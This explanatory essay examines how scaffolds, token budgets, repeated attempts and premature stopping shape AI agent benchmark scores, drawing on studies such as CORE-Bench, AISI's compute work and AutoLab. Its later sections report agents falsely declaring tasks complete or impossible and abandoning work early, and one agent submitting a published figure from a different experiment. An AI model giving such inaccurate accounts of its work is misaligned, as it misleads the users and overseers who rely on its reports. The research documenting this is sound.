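*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the preregistered prediction that stronger models cope better with a poor scaffold. It used 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts per question. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress. The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

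The largest difference was for Opus on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a 28-point gap. These scores leave out runs that crashed because the test software couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's service. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Leaving them out makes sense because the fault is little evidence about the design of the scaffolds. But it mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, and the excluded runs may not have been typical.

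The difference in tools is a more serious complication. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points reflect both the loop and the tools. In Starace's statistical model, the two scaffolds with identical tools gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct. Their tools could explain much of the gap, but so could a shared benefit from planning.

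The prediction that stronger models would show smaller gaps held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. This is likely because a strong model can answer an easy question with almost any scaffold, while on a hard question the scaffold can make more difference. The gap on the harder questions also varied by company, at 17 points for Gemini and only 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the figures may differ for users who have it on.

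Larger comparisons don't produce a simple rule either. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, the better models varied much less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73), but on another, how good a model was and how much it varied were barely related (+0.16). In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best scaffold for four of the five models depended on the collection of tasks.

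*MultiVerse* (2026) reports 57,024 comparisons between runs of the same model on the same task, one in a bare scaffold and the other in one of four scaffolds made for ordinary users. A low score in the bare scaffold did not reliably predict which combinations would improve. So a bad result in a bare scaffold isn't in itself a sign that the model is much more capable than it appeared.

### CORE-Bench, before and after

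*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes 36 points of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench to replacing the developers' own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, and the other 17 to corrected grading. At first, the weak scaffold had seemed to explain the whole rise. The developers had marked eight correct answers wrong, some because of tiny rounding differences and others because the question allowed more than one reading. They removed a ninth task because its data had disappeared from the web. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose such errors.

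The same change affected other models differently. Sonnet 4.5 went from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but Opus 4.1 did almost ten points better in the old scaffold, at 51%. The developers guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

The second guess has not held up well. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed errors and shortcuts from the benchmark and ran newer models on the resulting 39 tasks. The last column below shows results with Claude Code for the Claude models and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, for GPT-5.4. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold.

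| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Model maker's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score. For Opus 4.5, the model behind the original reversal, Claude Code led by about 8 points instead of 36. A lead of 8 points is within the margin of error for so few tasks. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks, the grading and some reasoning settings had changed, but the original 36-point gap probably came partly from the particular tasks as well as from the scaffold.

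The logs show that a model and a scaffold can together produce a failure. In one task under CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 noticed this, rebuilt the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. The broken links were an incidental obstacle, but a buyer would want to know how well each model dealt with them.

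Charts also caused problems. With GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent got the answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the models, this method succeeded 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code and fallen back on an image. The lower scores therefore came less from misreading images than from abandoning the code.

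For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each of the 39 tasks was solved with at least one scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Some of these successes may be luck, since trying several scaffolds also gives a model several attempts at each task.

### The Pokémon streams

Viewers who compared models by watching them play Pokémon in 2025 had much less information. Anthropic's Claude played with minimal scaffolding. Google's Gemini, in a separate stream run by an independent developer, received a text map that filled in as it explored. On the page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the developer asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information. The developer was also still building the scaffold during Gemini's first run. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at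 Pokémon?* quotes the developer as saying that Gemini got no walkthroughs. The closest thing to a hint was advice to talk to one character twice, which was necessary because of a bug in the game.

Using the same scaffold for every model removes some of these differences. In *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, an anonymous researcher ran all three models in a basic scaffold supplied by David Hershey of Anthropic, and became more convinced that progress in the game depends heavily on the scaffold and tools. But even a shared scaffold may suit one model better than another, as CORE-Agent did.

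OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished Pokémon FireRed using only the screen images. Newer models evidently need less support, but we can't tell from this whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have escaped its 80-hour trap in 2025 with Gemini's map.

### When a better scaffold adds little

METR's experiments are the main evidence that scaffold work often brings small returns. In the 2024 experiment, METR gave 195 fairly easy tasks to several versions of GPT-4. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions, raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to about 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and a second model, trained on human ratings, choose among them. These changes together added 8 points,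 which was not statistically significant.

Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR concluded that it is easy to accidentally make performance worse and, tentatively, that it is hard to make it dramatically better once a developer has trained a model to act as an agent. The models are now very old, and METR tried only some of the obvious techniques. It also spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26 points may be too high.

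METR's 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds came to a similar conclusion. The researcher, Jurkovic, resampled the results many times to see how often each commercial scaffold beat METR's. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate default scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

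Some of the failures came from using the products in an unusual way. People normally stay with Codex to answer its questions, but in METR's automated tests GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Jurkovic thought small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might bring moderate gains.

These findings fit the large effects on ARC-AGI-3 and in the mazes if better scaffolds help mostly by removing a handicap. The plain ARC scaffold discarded the model's reasoning, and the maze agents lost a description they relied on. METR started with scaffolds in which the model could already see its results, run commands and keep track of its work, and more engineering added little. Starace's 28 points may be an exception, depending on how much of the gap came from the tools. So when an agent fails in public, it is more useful to ask whether it lacked something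 basic than whether a more sophisticated scaffold exists.

### When the scaffold does the work

A success with an elaborate scaffold can make a model look more capable than it is. Someone who knew the community centre's website could write a scaffold that opened the right page, chose the room and left the model to type in the choir's name. The agent would book rooms reliably until the centre redesigned its site. The run would be poor evidence that the model can book rooms, because the person who wrote the scaffold would have done the difficult part.

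Yang and colleagues tested models on a task that involved checking departments' budget requests. A small open model scored 75.0% in a general scaffold, compared with 97.3% for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini then rewrote the small model's scaffold over 23 rounds of trial and error. The new scaffold had a fixed step-by-step plan, fewer tools and a check that blocked repeated messages. With it, the small model scored 98.3%, but it no longer had to plan the work because Gemini had already done so.

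The method had limits, and performance still depended on the model. When Yang and colleagues made the tasks more varied, so that one plan no longer fitted them all, average performance with the rewritten scaffolds fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The strongest of their three small models gained 48.8 points on average and the weakest 15.5. On two of the seven tasks, the weakest model scored zero with both the original and the rewritten scaffolds.

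New tasks are the best check for a hidden solution. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, play five games and revise the code twice. The gains on those five games were larger than the gains on games the models had not used for development. Results on CORE-Bench were better in a similar check. Nadgir and colleagues collected 19 more tasks, mostly from fields the benchmark had not covered, such as physics and engineering, and twelve versions of the Codex agent scored between 84% and 100% on them.

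Whether the support was built for the test also matters. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's memory features meet that standard, and so does Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but the budget plan doesn't. The standard isn't sufficient, because a general product can still do the work being tested, as a calculator would in an arithmetic exam. The written description in the mazes is fair help when testing whether a model can plan a route, but not when testing whether it can read a picture.

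An agent may also write its own supporting code. In one ARC-AGI-3 test that allowed programming, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added code for combat and moving patrols. Because Astra wrote these programs itself, they are evidence of what it can do when it can run code, whereas a person who supplied them would have given it much of the answer. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

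Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, recommend different tests for different purposes. To learn how a model will perform in ordinary use, testers should test it only with the scaffold that people will use. To estimate its maximum performance, they should try several scaffolds and take the best score. The second method needs the checks above, because the winning scaffold may contain part of the answer and the highest of several scores is usually slightly inflated by luck. Testers can guard against both problems by running the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

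## Token budgets, time limits and repeated attempts

Even with a good scaffold, an agent can finish a job only if the tester lets it run for long enough. Most tests limit an agent's tokens, time, spending or number of actions, and many let it submit only one answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measures how much these limits lower scores across 12 models and seven benchmarks.

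In the main experiment, the researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro contains real software engineering problems. FrontierMath covers expert-level mathematics, while Humanity's Last Exam has hard questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, models reply in medical conversations, and a grader marks the replies against criteria written by doctors. The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, a suite of 71 short cyber tasks and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

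Every agent in the main experiment had the same simple scaffold and a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if three answers in a row meant the same thing. Each model made ten runs per task. In five of them, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

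### Reading a success curve

McFadyen and colleagues report their results as curves that show how the average score rises as runs use more tokens. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be the score the run eventually earns, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run's own curve and the average over $N$ runs are

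$$S_i(t)=s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),\qquad S_{\text{agg}}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the choir's agent makes five attempts to book a room, each with a budget of 5 million tokens. Three succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens. The success curve reaches 40% by 1 million tokens and 60% by 5 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million would report 40% and count the third success as a failure, even though the agent would have booked the room with another 3 million tokens.

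So when a curve is still rising at the limit, some of the failures may record only where the tester stopped. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the score in that case as a lower bound. To judge whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If $B$ is the limit and $y(t)$ is the height of the curve, the slope at the limit is

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

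in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if $g$ is below 1. It was above 1 for all six models on TerminalBench, for all ten tested on the short cyber tasks, and for three of the five tested on The Last Ones.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, the curves of both the oldest and the newest model levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because agents stop trying. On every benchmark in the main experiment except TerminalBench, more than 90% of runs without feedback ended with tokens unused because the agent kept giving the same answer.

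### Where more tokens helped

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual level. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the comparison starts from the top of the range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
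| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are very uncertain, with margins of error almost as large as the gains. The researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one is worth about 8 points. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also combines the effects of thinking for longer and submitting more answers, since extra tokens allow both. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by trying every option, but it could still guess at the rest.

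TerminalBench looks insensitive to budget only because the increase from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is so small. The 7.3 million figure is an estimate of what agents use within the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes. HealthBench does appear insensitive to budget, since a budget more than 600 times the usual one barely improved performance.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. In HealthBench the agent has no tools, so it can reread its reply but cannot test whether the advice is right. McFadyen and colleagues add that scores might also have stayed flat because the scaffold was poor or the grader could not distinguish better answers.

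Even when an agent can check its work, a larger budget doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, reports that success on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose with spending, but that extra money bought no meaningful improvement in one run on a benchmark of defensive work. There, the money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key piece of data. Even on Cybench, the effect depends on the model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger budget brought one model negligible gains.

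Agents can also use a large token budget on the wrong plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that try to improve other models through further training. On its hardest benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, which is within the normal variation between runs. The agent had used the extra tokens to refine a strategy it never reconsidered. This kind of failure is better evidence of a limit on capability than one that ends when the tokens run out, although a different scaffold might still prompt the agent to change course.

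### Why a fixed budget may understate newer models

McFadyen and colleagues measured three things to find out what had improved between generations of models. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves a task within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so. They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six remaining benchmarks and greater reliability on all except HealthBench, but they were clearly more efficient on only four.

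A fixed token budget would overstate newer models' gains if they had mainly become more efficient, because they would fit more work into it. It understates their gains when the tasks they have become able to solve are long. AISI compared 289 software and cyber tasks and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

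A larger token budget can greatly increase estimated time horizons. AISI measures the horizon at a success rate of 80%, which is stricter than the usual 50%. For the best models on its short cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is longer than any task the models attempted. AISI gives the length of the longest task in the suite as 12 hours.

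The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is strongest for hacking. McFadyen and colleagues compared how steeply each model's curve climbed, once it had started solving tasks, with the model's release date. On the short cyber tasks, the rank correlation across ten models was 0.94, so nearly every newer model had a steeper curve than the one before. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath it was 0.60, but with six models a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven. On the other three benchmarks it was weak or close to zero.

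AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security firm Irregular, supports the same conclusion. It found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Many earlier models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens. However, AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

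### Credit for the best of many answers

These curves overstate how often a user would get the right answer. A run counts as a success even if an agent without feedback submits the right answer and then finishes with a wrong one. A user without the answer key couldn't tell which submission was right.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by counting only the first or only the last answer. The share of solved tasks fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept the right answer once they had it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

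Choosing the best of several attempts can be difficult without the reference answers. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Using the reference answers to choose the best of three runs for each task raised the average score by 4.5 points. Majority voting among the three runs raised the score by 0.5 points, and a consensus method lowered it by 0.2, although both cost three times as much as a single run.

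Feedback during the run is another kind of help that users may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers added 25 points when the agent learned whether each one was right, and 9 when it did not. Someone who asks a model an obscure history question usually can't tell it to keep guessing until it gets the right answer. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

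Coding agents can often get feedback as they work by checking whether their code passes its tests. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of using tokens on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80% of the tasks when it made several separate attempts and the best was kept, but 58% when it revised its work after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, revision solved 93% and separate attempts solved 78%. With 20,000 tokens, revision solved nearly all of the tasks.

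A tester can also divide a budget among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues replaced one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, and by between 3 and 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Newer models generally gained less, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs.

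*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives more support to starting new runs. On its four benchmarks, several agent systems at first gained more from continuing a run than they would have from starting new ones. At the largest budgets, though, the combined results show that every system gained more when the extra tokens went to new runs. The best time to start a new run seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a tester who tries only one long run, or only short ones, may miss successes.

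### When the best run is only the luckiest

The 28-point gain on HealthBench may be partly due to grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader, an older language model, with two stronger ones. Where the stronger graders agreed, about 17% of the older model's scores were more than 0.20 too high, and about 18% were more than 0.20 too low. A task counted as solved if any one of ten runs met the threshold of 0.38, so one score that was too high could be enough. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but not necessarily of this measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

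The problem arises whenever someone takes the best of several noisy results. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied it in comparisons between models, running 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. They asked how well a perfect selector would do if it always sent a question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The obvious method is to use the highest success rate observed on each question, but the model that achieved it may have been partly lucky.

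If $L$ equally good models each make $G$ attempts, and the results of single attempts have standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate is too high by approximately

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}.$$

The error grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of attempts. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the best record after ten attempts each will on average be 7.9 out of ten. The obvious estimate would then put the selector's success rate at 79%, when its true rate is 50%.

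In the actual data the error was much smaller. It averaged 1.2% for accuracy, probably because most models got a given question right nearly every time or hardly ever, so luck had little effect. For cost it averaged 37.5%, which made the selector look cheaper than it would be. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how the error would shrink with more attempts. The correction is uncertain because in their simulations a reliable fit took about 50 attempts per question, and they had ten.

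After the correction, the perfect selector made 54% fewer errors than the best single model. The paper's subtitle gives a larger figure, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is based on ten attempts at every question by each of the 21 models, with a perfect, free judge picking a correct answer if there is one. The average cost per question was $9.34, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 41% to 74%, but the cost per task rose from $2.61 to $122.89.

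Real selectors do much worse. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent selectors, including a commercial product, did no better than sending every question to the best single model. So the 82% figure is closer to an upper limit for a group of models with an ideal judge than to a measure of how much a published score understates one model's ability.

### What a success costs

Published results often leave out budget limits. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget and 93% gave no cost limit.

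Testers have good reasons to keep budgets small. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and that running one leading model through GAIA once can cost $2,829. A cap can also keep a test informative. METR's 2026 review of ways to measure ability quotes AISI's explanation that success rates became too high to calculate a time horizon without the 2.5-million-token cap.

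One way to include money in a capability claim is to report the cost per success. If an attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $R$, and failed attempts can simply be repeated, the expected cost of a success is

$$v=\frac{C}{R}.$$

AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a task that an agent solves once in a hundred runs would cost about $1,000 per success. METR recommends counting all costs, including those of any experiments the agent runs. The time people spend checking the results would also count.

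The cost per success usually falls and then rises as the token budget grows. Very small budgets waste nearly all the money on runs that end too soon, and very large ones waste much of it prolonging runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their difficult tasks and suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget suits a buyer with many similar jobs, but testing only at that level can miss what a model can do at greater expense. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

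Nadgir and colleagues draw a similar distinction between researchers, who may want to know the most a model can do, and most practitioners, who care as much about the cost of an answer as about the answer itself. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that a single score serves neither group well. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he calls for plots of performance against compute, and for safety frameworks that account for realistic high-spending use.

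Whether a success that is too expensive to repeat should count as a capability depends on what people need. An agent that costs $1,000 to run for each room booking is useless to a choir that needs another booking next week. But a mathematical proof has to be found only once. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and it will stay valid even if nobody pays for another run.

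AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that in tests of dangerous abilities, a single rare success "can be the whole point of the test". Its tool for ending tests early therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The cost of such a success may also fall as token prices drop.

An unrepeated success is weak evidence that an agent will solve the next problem. If an agent solves one hard problem and nobody reports how many attempts it made, readers can't tell whether another success would take two runs or two thousand. METR notes that OpenAI reported how the model's chance of solving the unit distance problem varied with the amount of computing. Readers can use this to estimate how much computing a second success on that problem would take, but not how much a different problem would require.

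## Agents that stop before their resources run out

A larger token budget helps only if the agent uses it. Suppose an agent with a budget of 5 million tokens is trying to book a room for a choir. It sees that the centre's main hall is taken on Thursday and, after using 60,000 tokens, reports that the centre has no rooms free, without checking the two smaller rooms. It would probably have sent the same report with a budget of 50 million tokens.

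*SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of errors in agent systems, lists stopping too early as a separate failure, in which the agent ends a task before taking all the necessary steps although nothing has visibly gone wrong. This is common on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent decided to stop, after a median of 32% of the allowed time. On another benchmark, FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit.

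### What an early stop looks like

An agent that stops early usually submits its work and declares the job done. On AutoLab, agents claimed the work was complete in 87% of the stops they chose themselves, and mentioned time in only 3%. They tended to stop right after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs.

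*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on arranging care for simulated patients, for example by finding out who would pay for a walker and ordering it. Each run was limited to 150 actions. Of the 1,053 runs that missed a required outcome, 71% ended because the agent called the "finish" tool with work still open, while 219 reached the action limit. In nearly all the runs that ended early, the agent had done some of the work. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% were false because the run had not achieved everything required.

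Some agents hand in plainly partial work, and others declare the task impossible. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools, a small Gemini model delivered a partial file of 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. *PaperBench* (2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often quit early, claiming it had finished or met a problem it could not solve.

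An agent can also let time pass without working. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. At the longer limits, two Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish, while two GPT models ran commands in the background and kept working. Agents that run businesses sometimes sleep for long stretches, and agents doing open-ended research have left much of their budgets unspent.

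Finally, an agent may add a caveat instead of doing the further work needed. In half of the OWE-Bench runs, the agent warned that its solution might not hold up on new cases. The models later overestimated how those runs would score on hidden cases by as much as they did for the other runs. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on the first explanation that looked defensible and wrote their report after one shallow pass. When an outside program prevented them from stopping, they tried more combinations, though in one run the agent still kept its original method after the extra search.

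### Learning a hidden judge's taste

Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* studies effort more closely, using a task that makes it easy to measure. The agent writes instructions for composing poems. A second model writes poems from them, and a third scores the poems against a rubric, hidden from the agent, that rewards features of a particular poet's style. Each scored poem uses one "label" from the agent's fixed budget. Within that budget, the agent can test instructions on any number of poems, study the scores and try again. It then submits its best instructions, which the researchers test on new topics.

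Some judges are harder to please than others, so the researchers put the scores on a common scale. If $S$ is the average score, $S_0$ the score with no guidance and $S_R$ the score of a writer who can see the rubric, the normalised score is

$$\hat S=\frac{S-S_0}{S_R-S_0}.$$

An agent that learns nothing scores about 0, and one that does as well as a writer who has seen the rubric scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible because that writer's instructions may not be the best ones.

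The agents learned from the labels, but they used a smaller share of larger budgets. The Fulcrum team tried to change that in a follow-up study in June 2026. They split a run's performance into efficiency, which is how much the score improves per label, and propensity, which is how much of the label budget the agent uses before it stops. A poor score can come from an agent that learns quickly but stops after using a tenth of its labels, or from one that uses them all and learns little. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent and five judges.

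The team began by adding to the prompt. In one addition, they told the agent that the task was learnable and that some instructions would get near-perfect scores of around 9 on the judge's scale, so an agent scoring around 4 was far from the best result. In another, they gave general advice, such as testing very different hypotheses and running controlled comparisons. Telling the agent that the task was learnable raised scores substantially. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 labels, this addition alone raised the normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412.

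Agents given both additions used no more labels than before. With a budget of 10,000, they used fewer labels but about 1.3 times as many tokens, and they finished with higher scores. They therefore used labels more efficiently, but the gain may well have come from greater effort as measured in tokens, since they did more thinking about each batch of scores.

To raise propensity, the team changed the scaffold. The two most successful changes shortened the history the agent carried. The first, called handoff, shut the agent down whenever it submitted and started a new one in the same workspace, with the saved instructions, its predecessor's summary and all the earlier results. The second, a form of context compaction, summarised the history every 40,000 tokens. Handoff combined with the longer prompt roughly doubled the score at every budget.

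Fresh starts helped even when agents were already using nearly all their labels. The team had 1,000 labels and told each of five successive agents that it had 200. This produced better scores than a single prompted run, using about as many labels but roughly 2.4 times as many tokens. Progress per token was about the same as before, but the agents kept reasoning for longer.

Pressing the agent more directly did not work. In one version, the scaffold saved each final submission and sent a message telling the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent eventually replied that it had run out of options or reached the best result, then kept answering the messages without using any more labels. On average, more than half of the labels were left. New agents generally went on to find better instructions, so many of these claims were probably wrong.

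In another version, the agent learned that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95% of its labels. It used them, often by retesting instructions on very large batches of poems, but its score improved little. A long prompt urging the agent to really try did not help, and neither did a manager agent that divided the budget among several other agents.

Pleasing a poetry judge is very different from most paid work, and the results came mainly from one model. Newer models may still have the problem. Fulcrum Research found that Claude Fable 5 beat every other model with small budgets but levelled off at the largest, scoring about the same as Opus 4.6.

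### What the unused time was worth

Stopping early matters little if the agent had nothing left to gain. To test whether stopped agents could have gained more, Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with other runs by the same model on the same task that had scores within 5 points of it when it stopped and kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The comparison suggests that many of the stopped agents quit too soon, although none of them was made to continue.

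The researchers then used the recorded runs to work out what would have happened if the scaffold had started a new run whenever an agent quit, and kept the best result. Within the same time limit, scores would have risen by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. This works only if someone can tell which result is best. Submitting the last attempt instead would have lowered scores by about 8 points compared with a single run.

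Persistence also affects how models compare. The table gives each model's average gain on AutoLab after the first 5% of the time limit, both per full time limit and per equal amount of time worked.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median time used | Gain per time limit | Gain per working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
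| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

The two models that ranked lowest by the usual measure made the fastest progress while they worked. Part of their lead in the last column exists because gains come more easily early in a run, when these models did all their work. But when Zheng and colleagues compared progress only between 5% and 20% of the time limit, the two still ranked first and third.

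Early stops also flatten the curves that show how scores rise with time. If $W(t)$ is the share of runs still working at time $t$ and $r(t)$ is how fast those runs are improving on average, the slope of the average curve is

$$\text{slope}(t)=W(t)\,r(t).$$

On AutoLab, the rate at which scores rose fell from 79.7 points per full time limit early in the runs to 9.1 late in the runs, while the share of agents still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44. On a logarithmic scale, agents stopping accounts for 28% of the slowdown. The rest came from slower progress by agents that kept going, so scores would have risen more slowly late in the runs even if every agent had kept working.

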